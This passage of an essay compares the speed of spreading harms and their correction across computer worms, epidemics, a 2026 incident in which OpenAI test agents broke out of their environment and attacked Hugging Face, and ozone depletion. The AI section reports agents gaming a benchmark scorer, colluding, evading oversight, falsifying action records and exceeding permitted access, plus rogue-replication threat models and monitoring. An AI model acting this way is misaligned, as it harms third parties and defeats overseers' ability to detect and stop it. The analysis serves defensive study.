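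Slammer also shows where the exponential formula stops working. Doubling every 8.5 seconds for an hour would produce a 128-digit number of infected machines. The real number was at least 75,000, because the worm ran out of network capacity after about three minutes and out of victims soon afterwards. After that, further delay caused more disruption but hardly any more infections. Responding in half an hour instead of an hour would have saved almost no machines, although the formula predicts an enormous improvement. A faster response helps most if it arrives while the harm is still growing, so a defender who is far too slow may have to become many times faster before gaining much.

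Saturation can also help defenders. The Blaster worm, which appeared in August 2003, doubled about every nine minutes in its first hours. Within eight hours the number of active infected machines had started to fall, halving about every 12 hours. Blaster shrank because it was running out of vulnerable machines while people patched, disconnected or filtered the rest. That correction would have been far too weak to shrink it at its initial growth rate. The rule that c must exceed r applies to the current growth rate, which falls as targets run out. Blaster had still infected over 100,000 machines by the time it began to shrink, and some computers carried it a year later.

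### How fast a response has to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worm outbreaks to find out how quickly an automatic system would have to react to contain them. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red had infected, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. They called a defence completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

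They compared two defences, blacklisting and content filtering. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so the defender has to identify each newly infected machine separately. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. Once someone has identified the code, the filter stops every copy, including copies sent from machines that nobody yet knows are infected.

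To contain the worm, defenders had to blacklist each infected machine within 20 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine needs about 12,000 attempts to find a victim, which takes 20 minutes at ten attempts a second. If defenders block each machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. If they are slower, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine, however many they block.

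With content filtering, the deadline was two hours. The deadline formula applies here because the worm spreads freely until the filter starts. A worm that starts on one machine and grows exponentially reaches 3,600 machines (1% of the total) after about 2 hours 40 minutes on average. The simulated deadline is shorter at least partly because some worms happen to spread faster than average early on, and a defence that works only against the average worm fails regularly. The simulated worm also doubled faster than Code Red, which had a reported doubling time of 37 minutes, so defenders might have had somewhat longer against the real worm.

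The deadlines shrink in proportion to the worm's speed. Against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, filtering has to start within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and blacklisting within 3. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering has to start within about 2 minutes. Slammer tried addresses faster still but had fewer possible victims, and the same simulated defence would also have had to start within a little over 2 minutes. No human organisation can notice an attack, agree on what it is and install a filter everywhere in that time, but a machine could if people had given it permission beforehand.

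All these deadlines assume that every computer on the internet takes part in the defence. In more realistic simulations, Moore and colleagues had the 100 best-connected networks filter all traffic through them, which covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm trying 100 addresses a second could still infect 18% of its targets, even if the filters started in under a second. It spread more slowly because it could use only the remaining routes, but it kept growing. Placement mattered more than numbers, since filters at the edges of half of all customer networks (over 5,000 of them) did much worse than filters at the 100 best-connected networks.

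The large networks would have to be cooperating closely before the attack. Aligned systems face the same difficulty, even when they are the majority, if they guard their own networks and leave gaps between them. The numbers apply to the internet of 2001 and to worms that choose addresses at random. An attacker that already has a list of vulnerable machines can skip the search, leaving defenders even less time.

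### A worm released to stop a worm

If people respond too slowly, one option is to send a program that spreads as fast as the attacker. Someone tried this in August 2003 against Blaster, a worm that exploited a Windows flaw Microsoft had patched on 16 July. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003), Welchia also exploited an older flaw, made Windows 2000 machines unstable and installed a file server that weakened their security.

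The US Navy had avoided Blaster by updating its antivirus software. It had spent about a month testing Microsoft's patch and was preparing to install it when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 of the Navy's computers nearly stopped. The antivirus company Symantec had no update for Welchia until that Monday night, after the worm had affected thousands of machines. The Navy's contractor began installing the update within minutes of receiving it, and the Navy said the next afternoon that it had contained the worm, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003).

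Captain Chris Christopher, who spoke for the Navy's network, defended the slow testing of the patch by pointing to earlier patches that had caused problems. He told Route Fifty, speaking of erring on the side of caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." He wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier. The delay model ignores this trade-off. Testing makes T longer, but a correction that skips testing can cause harm of its own, as Welchia did.

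In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to a security mailing list, Nicholas Weaver (2003) passed on a report that three quarters of the Navy's network had been unusable. He thought this should end the discussion of defensive worms. Three years later, in *White worms don't work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) explained why Welchia, which was supposed to cure Blaster infections, had been more disruptive than Blaster itself. Blaster searched for new victims fairly slowly, whereas Welchia flooded networks with test messages to find out which machines were switched on. They also doubted that Welchia's author meant well. The worm left a back door on the machines it "cleaned", and they thought it removed Blaster mainly to get rid of a competitor.

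A more careful author, or a more capable AI system, might have written a gentler worm, so Weaver and Ellis also tested counter-worms under better conditions. They simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, then released a counter-worm from a single machine. The counter-worm spread as fast as the malicious one and protected every machine it reached first. When they released it after the malicious worm had infected 0.01% of the machines, it saved fewer than 3% of the vulnerable machines in the median run. When they waited until 0.1% or more were infected, it made almost no difference.

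The malicious worm needs only about four minutes to infect 0.01% of the machines, which is 30 machines. Because the two worms grow at the same rate, the ratio between them then stays at about 30 to 1 until no vulnerable machines are left, and the counter-worm ends up with about 1 in 31. Even if both start at the same moment, the counter-worm would save only half on average. Defenders could use tricks to make their worm faster, but Weaver and Ellis point out that the attacker can use the same tricks.

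The result depends on the assumption that infected machines stay infected. Weaver and Ellis defend this assumption by noting that attackers usually close the hole behind them to keep others out. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy, in *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions*, study the opposite case, which they compare to predators and prey. Their predator worm can enter machines that the prey has infected, remove the prey and patch the hole. If both worms are equally fast, the number of machines infected by the prey starts to fall once the predator holds more machines than are still vulnerable.

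Their equations predict a much better outcome for the same head start. If 30 machines are infected when a single predator appears, and nobody removes either worm by hand, the prey still reaches about 70% of all machines at its peak, but the predator then removes it from every one. Across all 300,000 machines, the average time spent infected is about four minutes, roughly the length of the head start. Doubling the head start then roughly doubles the total harm, instead of multiplying it many times over.

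Whether a fast-spreading correction can make up for a late start depends largely on whether the attacker can close the security hole it used to get in. Even where the predator succeeds, it does so only after the attacker has controlled most of the machines for a short time. That may be acceptable if the attacker only uses their computing power, but not if it erases data or copies secrets in those four minutes.

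Other researchers have looked for ways to shorten the head start or limit the side effects. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed converting the malicious worm itself into a counter-worm, so that defenders would not have to write one, and simulated this with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer. Nicol and Liljenstam proved in *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* that kinds of active defence can be ranked by how well they fight worms. They suggested using such defences on networks that a single company or government agency owns, where the legal and ethical problems of entering other people's computers are smaller.

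The best detection systems Weaver and Ellis knew of raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. A counter-worm fast enough to be useful would have to start without waiting for a person, so it would also start at every false alarm.

Their preferred alternative is a small program, installed in advance with the owner's consent, that receives patches and instructions from the owner's administrators. It can be faster than any worm because the administrators already know where every machine is and don't need to search. It also reaches only the machines they intend. But it cannot reliably rescue a machine after an attacker has taken control and disabled the program, and it does nothing for owners who never installed it. The approach therefore makes T very short, but only for networks that prepared in advance.

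### Spread that nobody can see

Defenders can't respond to a harm until they notice it. The Slammer worm was obvious because it overloaded networks. Moore and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped searching for new targets after ten minutes and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would then probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines.

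Another worm of 2001, Code Red II, did hide for a while. It waited a day after infecting a machine, then restarted the machine and began to spread. Moore and colleagues explain that an administrator who noticed the machine attacking others and checked its records from around that time would therefore have found no sign of how the worm got in.

Epidemiologists have a condition for when hidden spread makes an outbreak uncontrollable. Christophe Fraser and colleagues set it out in 2004, after the SARS epidemic, for the simplest public health measure, isolating people who have symptoms. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one patient infects if nobody intervenes, and let θ be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any. Even if officials isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each patient has already infected θR₀ others on average. Isolation alone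 can therefore stop the outbreak only if

θR₀ < 1, or θ < 1/R₀

Fraser and colleagues estimated that R₀ for SARS was between 2 and 4 and that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms. Even at the top of both ranges, a patient perfectly isolated once symptoms appeared would infect only about 0.44 others (0.11 × 4), so the outbreak would shrink. For influenza, they put the share of transmission before symptoms at 30% to 50%. If that share is 40% and R₀ is 3, each patient infects 1.2 others before symptoms appear, and the outbreak keeps growing even if every patient is then perfectly isolated.

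Isolation is imperfect in practice, which makes the condition for stopping a disease stricter. If isolation prevents a fraction e of the infections that would follow symptoms, each patient infects R₀ × (θ + (1 − e)(1 − θ)) others. With an R₀ of 3 and a hidden share θ of 10%, isolation that is 80% effective stops the disease because each patient infects an average of 0.84 others, but at 70% the average is 1.11 and the disease keeps spreading. Health services could therefore control SARS only if they isolated patients fairly well.

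The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the same condition applied to computers. Defenders have to cut off each infected machine soon enough that it infects, on average, fewer than one other. For the worm in that simulation, they could in principle do this by reacting faster, because its attempts to spread were visible from the start. Reacting faster to visible signs doesn't help if the spreading looks like normal activity.

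Attackers can also hide by spreading slowly. An infection that doubles monthly and goes unnoticed for ten months reaches the same size as one that doubles daily for ten days, but by then it has done about 30 times as much harm, measured in unit-days. Slow growth is easier to reverse once defenders discover it. Removing a tenth of the infected machines each day easily outpaces monthly doubling but falls far short against daily doubling.

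Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings, which would mean that θ rises with capability. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had copied itself widely would have a θ close to 1, and guards that responded only to bad behaviour could not stop its spread however fast they acted. Health officials deal with hidden transmission by tracing a patient's contacts and quarantining them before they fall ill. The equivalent for computers is to search machines that show no sign of a problem, which requires much more work, more authority over other people's property and a very low rate of false alarms.

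## How fast AI agents could spread and how fast they have been caught

An advanced AI system would have to send far more data than the Slammer worm did to reach a new machine, because it would have to copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It would need computers with enough specialised chips to run the model, and either the money to rent them or a way to steal access. It would also have to hide, because its developer, a cloud company or the police could otherwise switch off the copies one by one.

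Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Sending one copy over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If each copy sends out one new copy at a time, the number of copies can double in that time, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. A connection ten times faster cuts the doubling time to about 13 minutes, so file size alone does little to slow the spread between well-connected data centres.

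Money would probably slow the spread more. If a copy costs $10,000 a month to run and earns $15,000, each month's earnings pay for one and a half times as many copies the next month, so the number doubles about every seven weeks. This limit doesn't apply to a system that steals its computing power. The slower spread gives defenders much longer to respond if they notice it, but a system that pays its bills looks like any other customer.

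METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do without human help, analysed this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought that authorities probably could not shut down stealthy groups of rogue AI systems. It nevertheless gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication, and concentrated on the more general abilities to adapt and to work autonomously. The conclusion about shutdowns applies to systems that have already spread and hidden, and is not an estimate of how likely they are to get that far.

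In AISI's controlled tests of replication, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. If copying takes five steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all five in about 8% of attempts. If it can try each step up to three times, its chance rises to about 72%. But like AISI's simulated company networks, these tests had no defenders, so they don't measure how often failed attempts would raise an alarm.

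METR later asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, running on the company's machines without permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to developers training models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and notes that METR found agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

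### An attack that spread without copying

A few months later, agents at OpenAI did something close to this. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software, with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages through a server meant only to supply them with software. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

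The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and METR thinks the simple cheat would have earned full marks.

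One agent posted the first message on the main message board late on 8 July. Three hours later 53 agents were posting, so the number had doubled about every 31 minutes, slightly faster than Code Red. Growth then slowed, and six hours after the first message 76 agents were posting. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

The agents recruited other agents rather than copying themselves. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any agent copied a model's weights. The agents needed no extra chips or money, because OpenAI had already started the agents they recruited and was paying to run them. A company that runs thousands of agents at once has already done most of the work that would slow down a self-copying system, such as paying for chips and starting each agent.

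Recruitment also left the agents dependent on OpenAI's machines. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, and activity fell sharply. By early that day, all 11 of the agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that some external process killed them unexpectedly but does not know what it was. The shutdown seems to have weakened the attack more than a day before anyone deliberately cut off the agents' access. It would have had much less effect on agents with copies running elsewhere.

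### Five delays

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several unauthorised acts between May and July. The table gives the dates in UTC, from OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

| What the agents did | Began | First noticed | Stopped | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through OpenAI's software server | 26 May | Around 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 5 July | 40 |
| Took administrator control of that server | 26 June | 27 June, by a monitoring tool that detected related activity | 5 July | 9 |
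| Ran code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | 9 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July | 4 |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 13 July | 2 |
| Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July, by a monitoring tool | 20 July | 1 |

The delays become shorter, but this is weak evidence that the defenders were improving. The later acts were more conspicuous, and Hugging Face ended two of them. The first two ended because the agents, like Slammer, overloaded the system they were using, a software server that stopped working late on 4 July. A group that used it less might have kept its access for longer.

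Staff and monitoring tools often noticed what the agents were doing quickly. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had taken control of the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

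After the server failed, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' login details and built a replacement. According to OpenAI, responders had found the message board more than a week earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's account as a series of warning signs that it missed or failed to act on. The longest delay was within a single company, between the first of the four jobs of correction (noticing) and the second (deciding).

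The replacement server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents exploited another that neither OpenAI nor the server software's developer had known about.

In the Hugging Face break-in, agents went from the first leak to broad control in about a day, before anyone stopped them. An agent first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Agents ran their first command on one of the company's machines at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

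Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It told the police and published a disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the connection only after 19 July, when other agents attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert.

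On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face took two days to shut the agents out. OpenAI, which was running them, took nine days from the break-in to identify them and begin containing them.

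Identification matters because a victim can secure only its own systems. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but it had to ask Modal to remove the agents from a machine at Modal, and only OpenAI could switch off the models. OpenAI kept running agents of the same kind between 13 and 20 July, and on 19 July some of them took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The people affected can wait much longer to hear about an incident. One involving a Medicare portal happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the US government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

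### What other AI systems did

No AI system is known to have acted against the agents. OpenAI credits the alerts of 27 June and 19 July to a cybersecurity monitoring tool and does not mention an AI model raising either one. OpenAI already used AI to read the written reasoning of some models, but had focused on the coding agents its employees used rather than on training and tests.

OpenAI says the AI monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These results are encouraging, but the monitors were tested on a known attack after investigators had learned what to look for, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alarm also might not have led to action,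 since staff had looked into one on 27 June and let the test continue.

The company's new rules deal with that problem more directly. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. At the rate agents first joined the message board, their number would grow about fourfold in that hour. The hour is still far shorter than the eleven and a half hours between the first leak at Hugging Face and the first command. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it alerts do not answer. This would be a form of standing permission, and a mistaken shutdown would only interrupt an experiment.

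Roughly 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but there is little sign that they opposed it. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. At most about 53 of the 500 therefore came from that group. METR does not describe the remaining 450 or so as a group. Some had probably finished before the attack started, since many of the early agents were short-lived, and others may have arrived as it was ending.

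METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering, and the third obeyed. So one AI agent did restrain another, but both belonged to a group that was breaking into a company. A more typical agent noted that the attack was outside its task and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

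METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people. None did, some because they thought it was not their job and others because they saw no way to do it. Developers could easily give agents a channel for reporting one another, which would also allow the rewards that Carlsmith proposed. But so few agents thought of reporting that a channel alone would probably have changed little.

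Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. This is evidence against relying on rivalry to stop AI systems from colluding, at least when they are nearly identical. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and it found that the research model had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training and been rewarded for it. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, such as varied systems with opposed roles, were almost entirely absent, so the attack doesn't test whether they work.

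The case was easy for guards in one respect, because METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people, although they put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer. On 9 July agents began working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and two days later they could make a record show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 of the records METR examined contained small tests of such methods. A guard that relies on these records could be misled, and its developers would have had two days to discover the agents' work before it succeeded.

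### AI in the investigation

AI systems did help people understand the attack afterwards. Hugging Face's responders first tried commercial models, but safeguards against misuse blocked them because the models could not distinguish responders from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the agents in the test, so the attackers did not face the restrictions that delayed the defenders. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

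METR had to read over a thousand records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them over six days on OpenAI's premises, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators say the work would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. They also found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

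In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy for a second opinion, it said the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so it was reviewing agents that included copies of itself. Goel and colleagues' results on AI judges would lead one to expect such leniency.

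### What the clean-up missed

The replacement server of 6 July had none of the old messages on it, but two days later agents had built a new message board. OpenAI says the model responsible had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Staff had removed the messages, but the habit remained in the model's weights, so any new agent running that model would have it too, even if no agent had hidden anything on the server.

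Keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server also survived. On 19 July, agents running a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original break-in. The earlier agents didn't need to be running for this to work.

OpenAI's second clean-up was much more thorough. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, shut down six of their processes and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. Six days later, they found another version of the models still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

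Once OpenAI decided to act, it took only hours to remove most of what the agents had built, which supports METR's earlier judgement that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust against active shutdown. But OpenAI owned the machines and had legal authority over them. The models it was looking for had also made little attempt to hide from people, and it still missed one for six days.

### Four missing measurements and a drill

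The July attack gives real dates for several delays, but most of what a forecast needs is still missing.

| Measurement | What the July attack provides |
|---|---|
| Doubling time in realistic conditions | About 31 minutes at first for recruiting agents that were already running, and nothing for copying weights |
| Delay at each stage | Dates for most stages at OpenAI, but not when Hugging Face first noticed |
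| Share of cases that AI stops without human action | No known case |
| Copies left after clean-up | One further version found after six days, with no independent count |

Better investigations could fill some of these gaps. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after each incident, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's response from the investigation. Even if every known incident were investigated, the results would make detection look better than it is, because they would leave out the incidents nobody noticed.

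A planned drill would avoid that bias. An AI developer, a cloud company and an ordinary business could build a network with no physical connection to the internet and have staff do routine work on it for several months. The organisers would start a model at a time unknown to the security staff and instruct it to keep as many copies of itself running as possible. They could use a fairly weak model that anyone can already download, and pad its files so that they took as long to copy as a leading model's. The model would have to get computing power on the network by earning play money or breaking in.

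The organisers would record every copy on separate hardware that the agents could not reach, since agents can falsify records on machines they control. They would calculate the doubling time from the number of copies over time. They would also record when a guard or person first noticed the spread, when someone with authority decided to act, when the first machine went offline and when the last copy stopped. After the defenders declared the network clean, the organisers would compare the defenders' list with their own to count any remaining copies.

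To learn what AI guards contribute, the organisers would run the drill in three versions. In the first, people would defend the network alone. In the second, AI guards could raise alarms, and in the third they could also disconnect machines without human approval. Only the third version can show how often AI stops an outbreak by itself. The organisers should run that version once with guards built on the same model as the attacker and once with guards from another developer. They should also include periods without an attack, to count the healthy machines that guards disconnect by mistake.

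If the guards stopped the outbreak in all of 20 drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that they fail less than about 1% of the time would take 300 drills without a failure. The first few drills would be most useful for finding the slowest stage, because a delay as long as the 40 days in OpenAI's case would be visible in a single drill.

The drill would itself be risky, because the attack on Hugging Face also began as a test in an isolated environment. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but let the agents use a shared server that could reach outside the environment. A drill would therefore need its own cables and power supply, and organisers who could cut both. Using a weaker model would reduce the danger further, but the result would then be only a lower limit on how fast a leading model could spread.

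In a real incident nobody has a complete list of copies, but two separate search teams can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one team finds 80 copies and the other finds 75, with 60 copies on both lists. The second team has found 60 of the first team's 80, or 75%, which suggests that its 75 copies are about 75% of all copies. The total is then about 100. Together the teams have found 95, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same AI model to search, they will tend to overlook the same copies, and more than five will remain.

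## How long environmental damage took to correct

If a factory stopped making a long-lived gas thirty years ago, most of what it released may still be in the air. Damage from such a gas is a stock harm, which means it depends on how much of the pollutant has built up rather than how much people are adding today.

A pollutant that builds up in the environment behaves like water in a bath. The tap is the yearly emissions, the drain is whatever removes the pollutant, and the damage depends on the water level. Halving emissions does not lower the level if the pollutant still enters faster than it drains. Even after emissions stop, the level takes time to fall.

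For many gases, natural processes remove a roughly fixed fraction of the stock each year. If the average molecule stays in the air for τ years, that fraction is about 1/τ. Once emissions stop, a stock of S₀ shrinks over t years to

S(t) = S₀e^(−t/τ)

If the gas has a lifetime of 100 years, 90% of it remains after 10 years, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. It takes 230 years for 90% of it to disappear.

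Suppose factories release one unit of this gas a year for 50 years. By then the air holds about 39 units, and about 0.39 units leave the air each year. If the factories halve their emissions to 0.5 units a year, the level keeps rising. It starts to fall only if they cut emissions by more than 61%. Even if they stop completely, nearly four fifths of the total damage is still to come, measured in unit-years (one unit in the air for one year).

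Each further year of emissions adds 100 unit-years of damage, whether it is the second year or the fiftieth. Delay therefore does less harm than it would if the damage kept doubling, but the damage lasts for centuries.

The table gives the main dates for three pollutants.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | About 1930 | 1923 | Large-scale coal burning from the 18th century |
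| First warning | 1974 | 1925 | 1896 (first calculation), 1965 (report to the US president) |
| First binding limits | Late 1970s in a few countries, 1987 by treaty | Early 1970s | 1997 by treaty |
| Peak emissions | Late 1980s | Early 1970s | Not yet |
| Peak stock | About 2000, over Antarctica | About the 1970s, in Americans' blood | Not yet |
| Expected recovery | 2066 or later, over Antarctica | A few years for blood, never for lost IQ | Thousands of years, unless people remove it |

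### The ozone layer

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1928 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. This made them safe to handle, but it also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

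In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs from most spray cans within about five years, but other uses grew, and world production was soon rising again.

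In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Models at the time predicted a loss of only a few per cent over many decades, because they left out the icy polar clouds that speed up ozone destruction. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had marked them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

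Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still making the flights over Antarctica that would confirm chlorine as the cause of the ozone hole. They acted on a strong theory and an alarming measurement, without waiting for proof that the two were linked.

But the treaty they signed only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As in the bath example, that cut was too small to stop the level of CFCs in the atmosphere from rising. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and in 2010 for the rest. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

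The stock of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, thirteen years after the Montreal Protocol, and has since fallen by about a third relative to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

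The Antarctic ozone hole may recover later than projected. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect it to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting a delay of up to ten years, because of space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials. As a rough calculation, if a third of the excess took 25 years to go, the rest would take another 50 at the same average pace, until about 2075.

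Governments took 13 of the 92 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and 2066 to reach a treaty. Most of the rest is the time the chemicals need to leave the atmosphere, which no government can shorten much now. CFCs are still leaking from old insulation and landfills, and chlorine and bromine from such compounds can stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025).

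Weather makes this slow recovery hard to see. The 2025 hole covered nearly 23 million square kilometres at its largest, the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it reached about 27 million, the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the change mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with chlorine at its 2000 level. One year's weather therefore changed the size of the hole about as much as 25 years of falling chlorine, and someone who had only those two years of data would conclude that the treaty was failing.

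In 2009, Newman and colleagues also simulated a world without the treaty. Assuming that emissions kept growing by 3% a year, they found that the world would have lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ultraviolet light would have increased enormously. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty prevented, since it assumes that nobody would have reacted as the ozone layer disappeared. But it shows how much worse the damage could have become before natural limits stopped it.

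### Catching illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was a cheap gas for making the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2006, and by 2010 the Montreal Protocol banned it everywhere, apart from minor exemptions. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking CFC-11 for decades, but the leaks should have slowed.

Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in May 2018 that this was not happening. They had no list of factories or sales. They measured how much CFC-11 was in the air at remote stations and worked out how much must be entering. In terms of the bath, the inflow is the change in the level plus whatever the drain removes:

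E = dS/dt + S/τ

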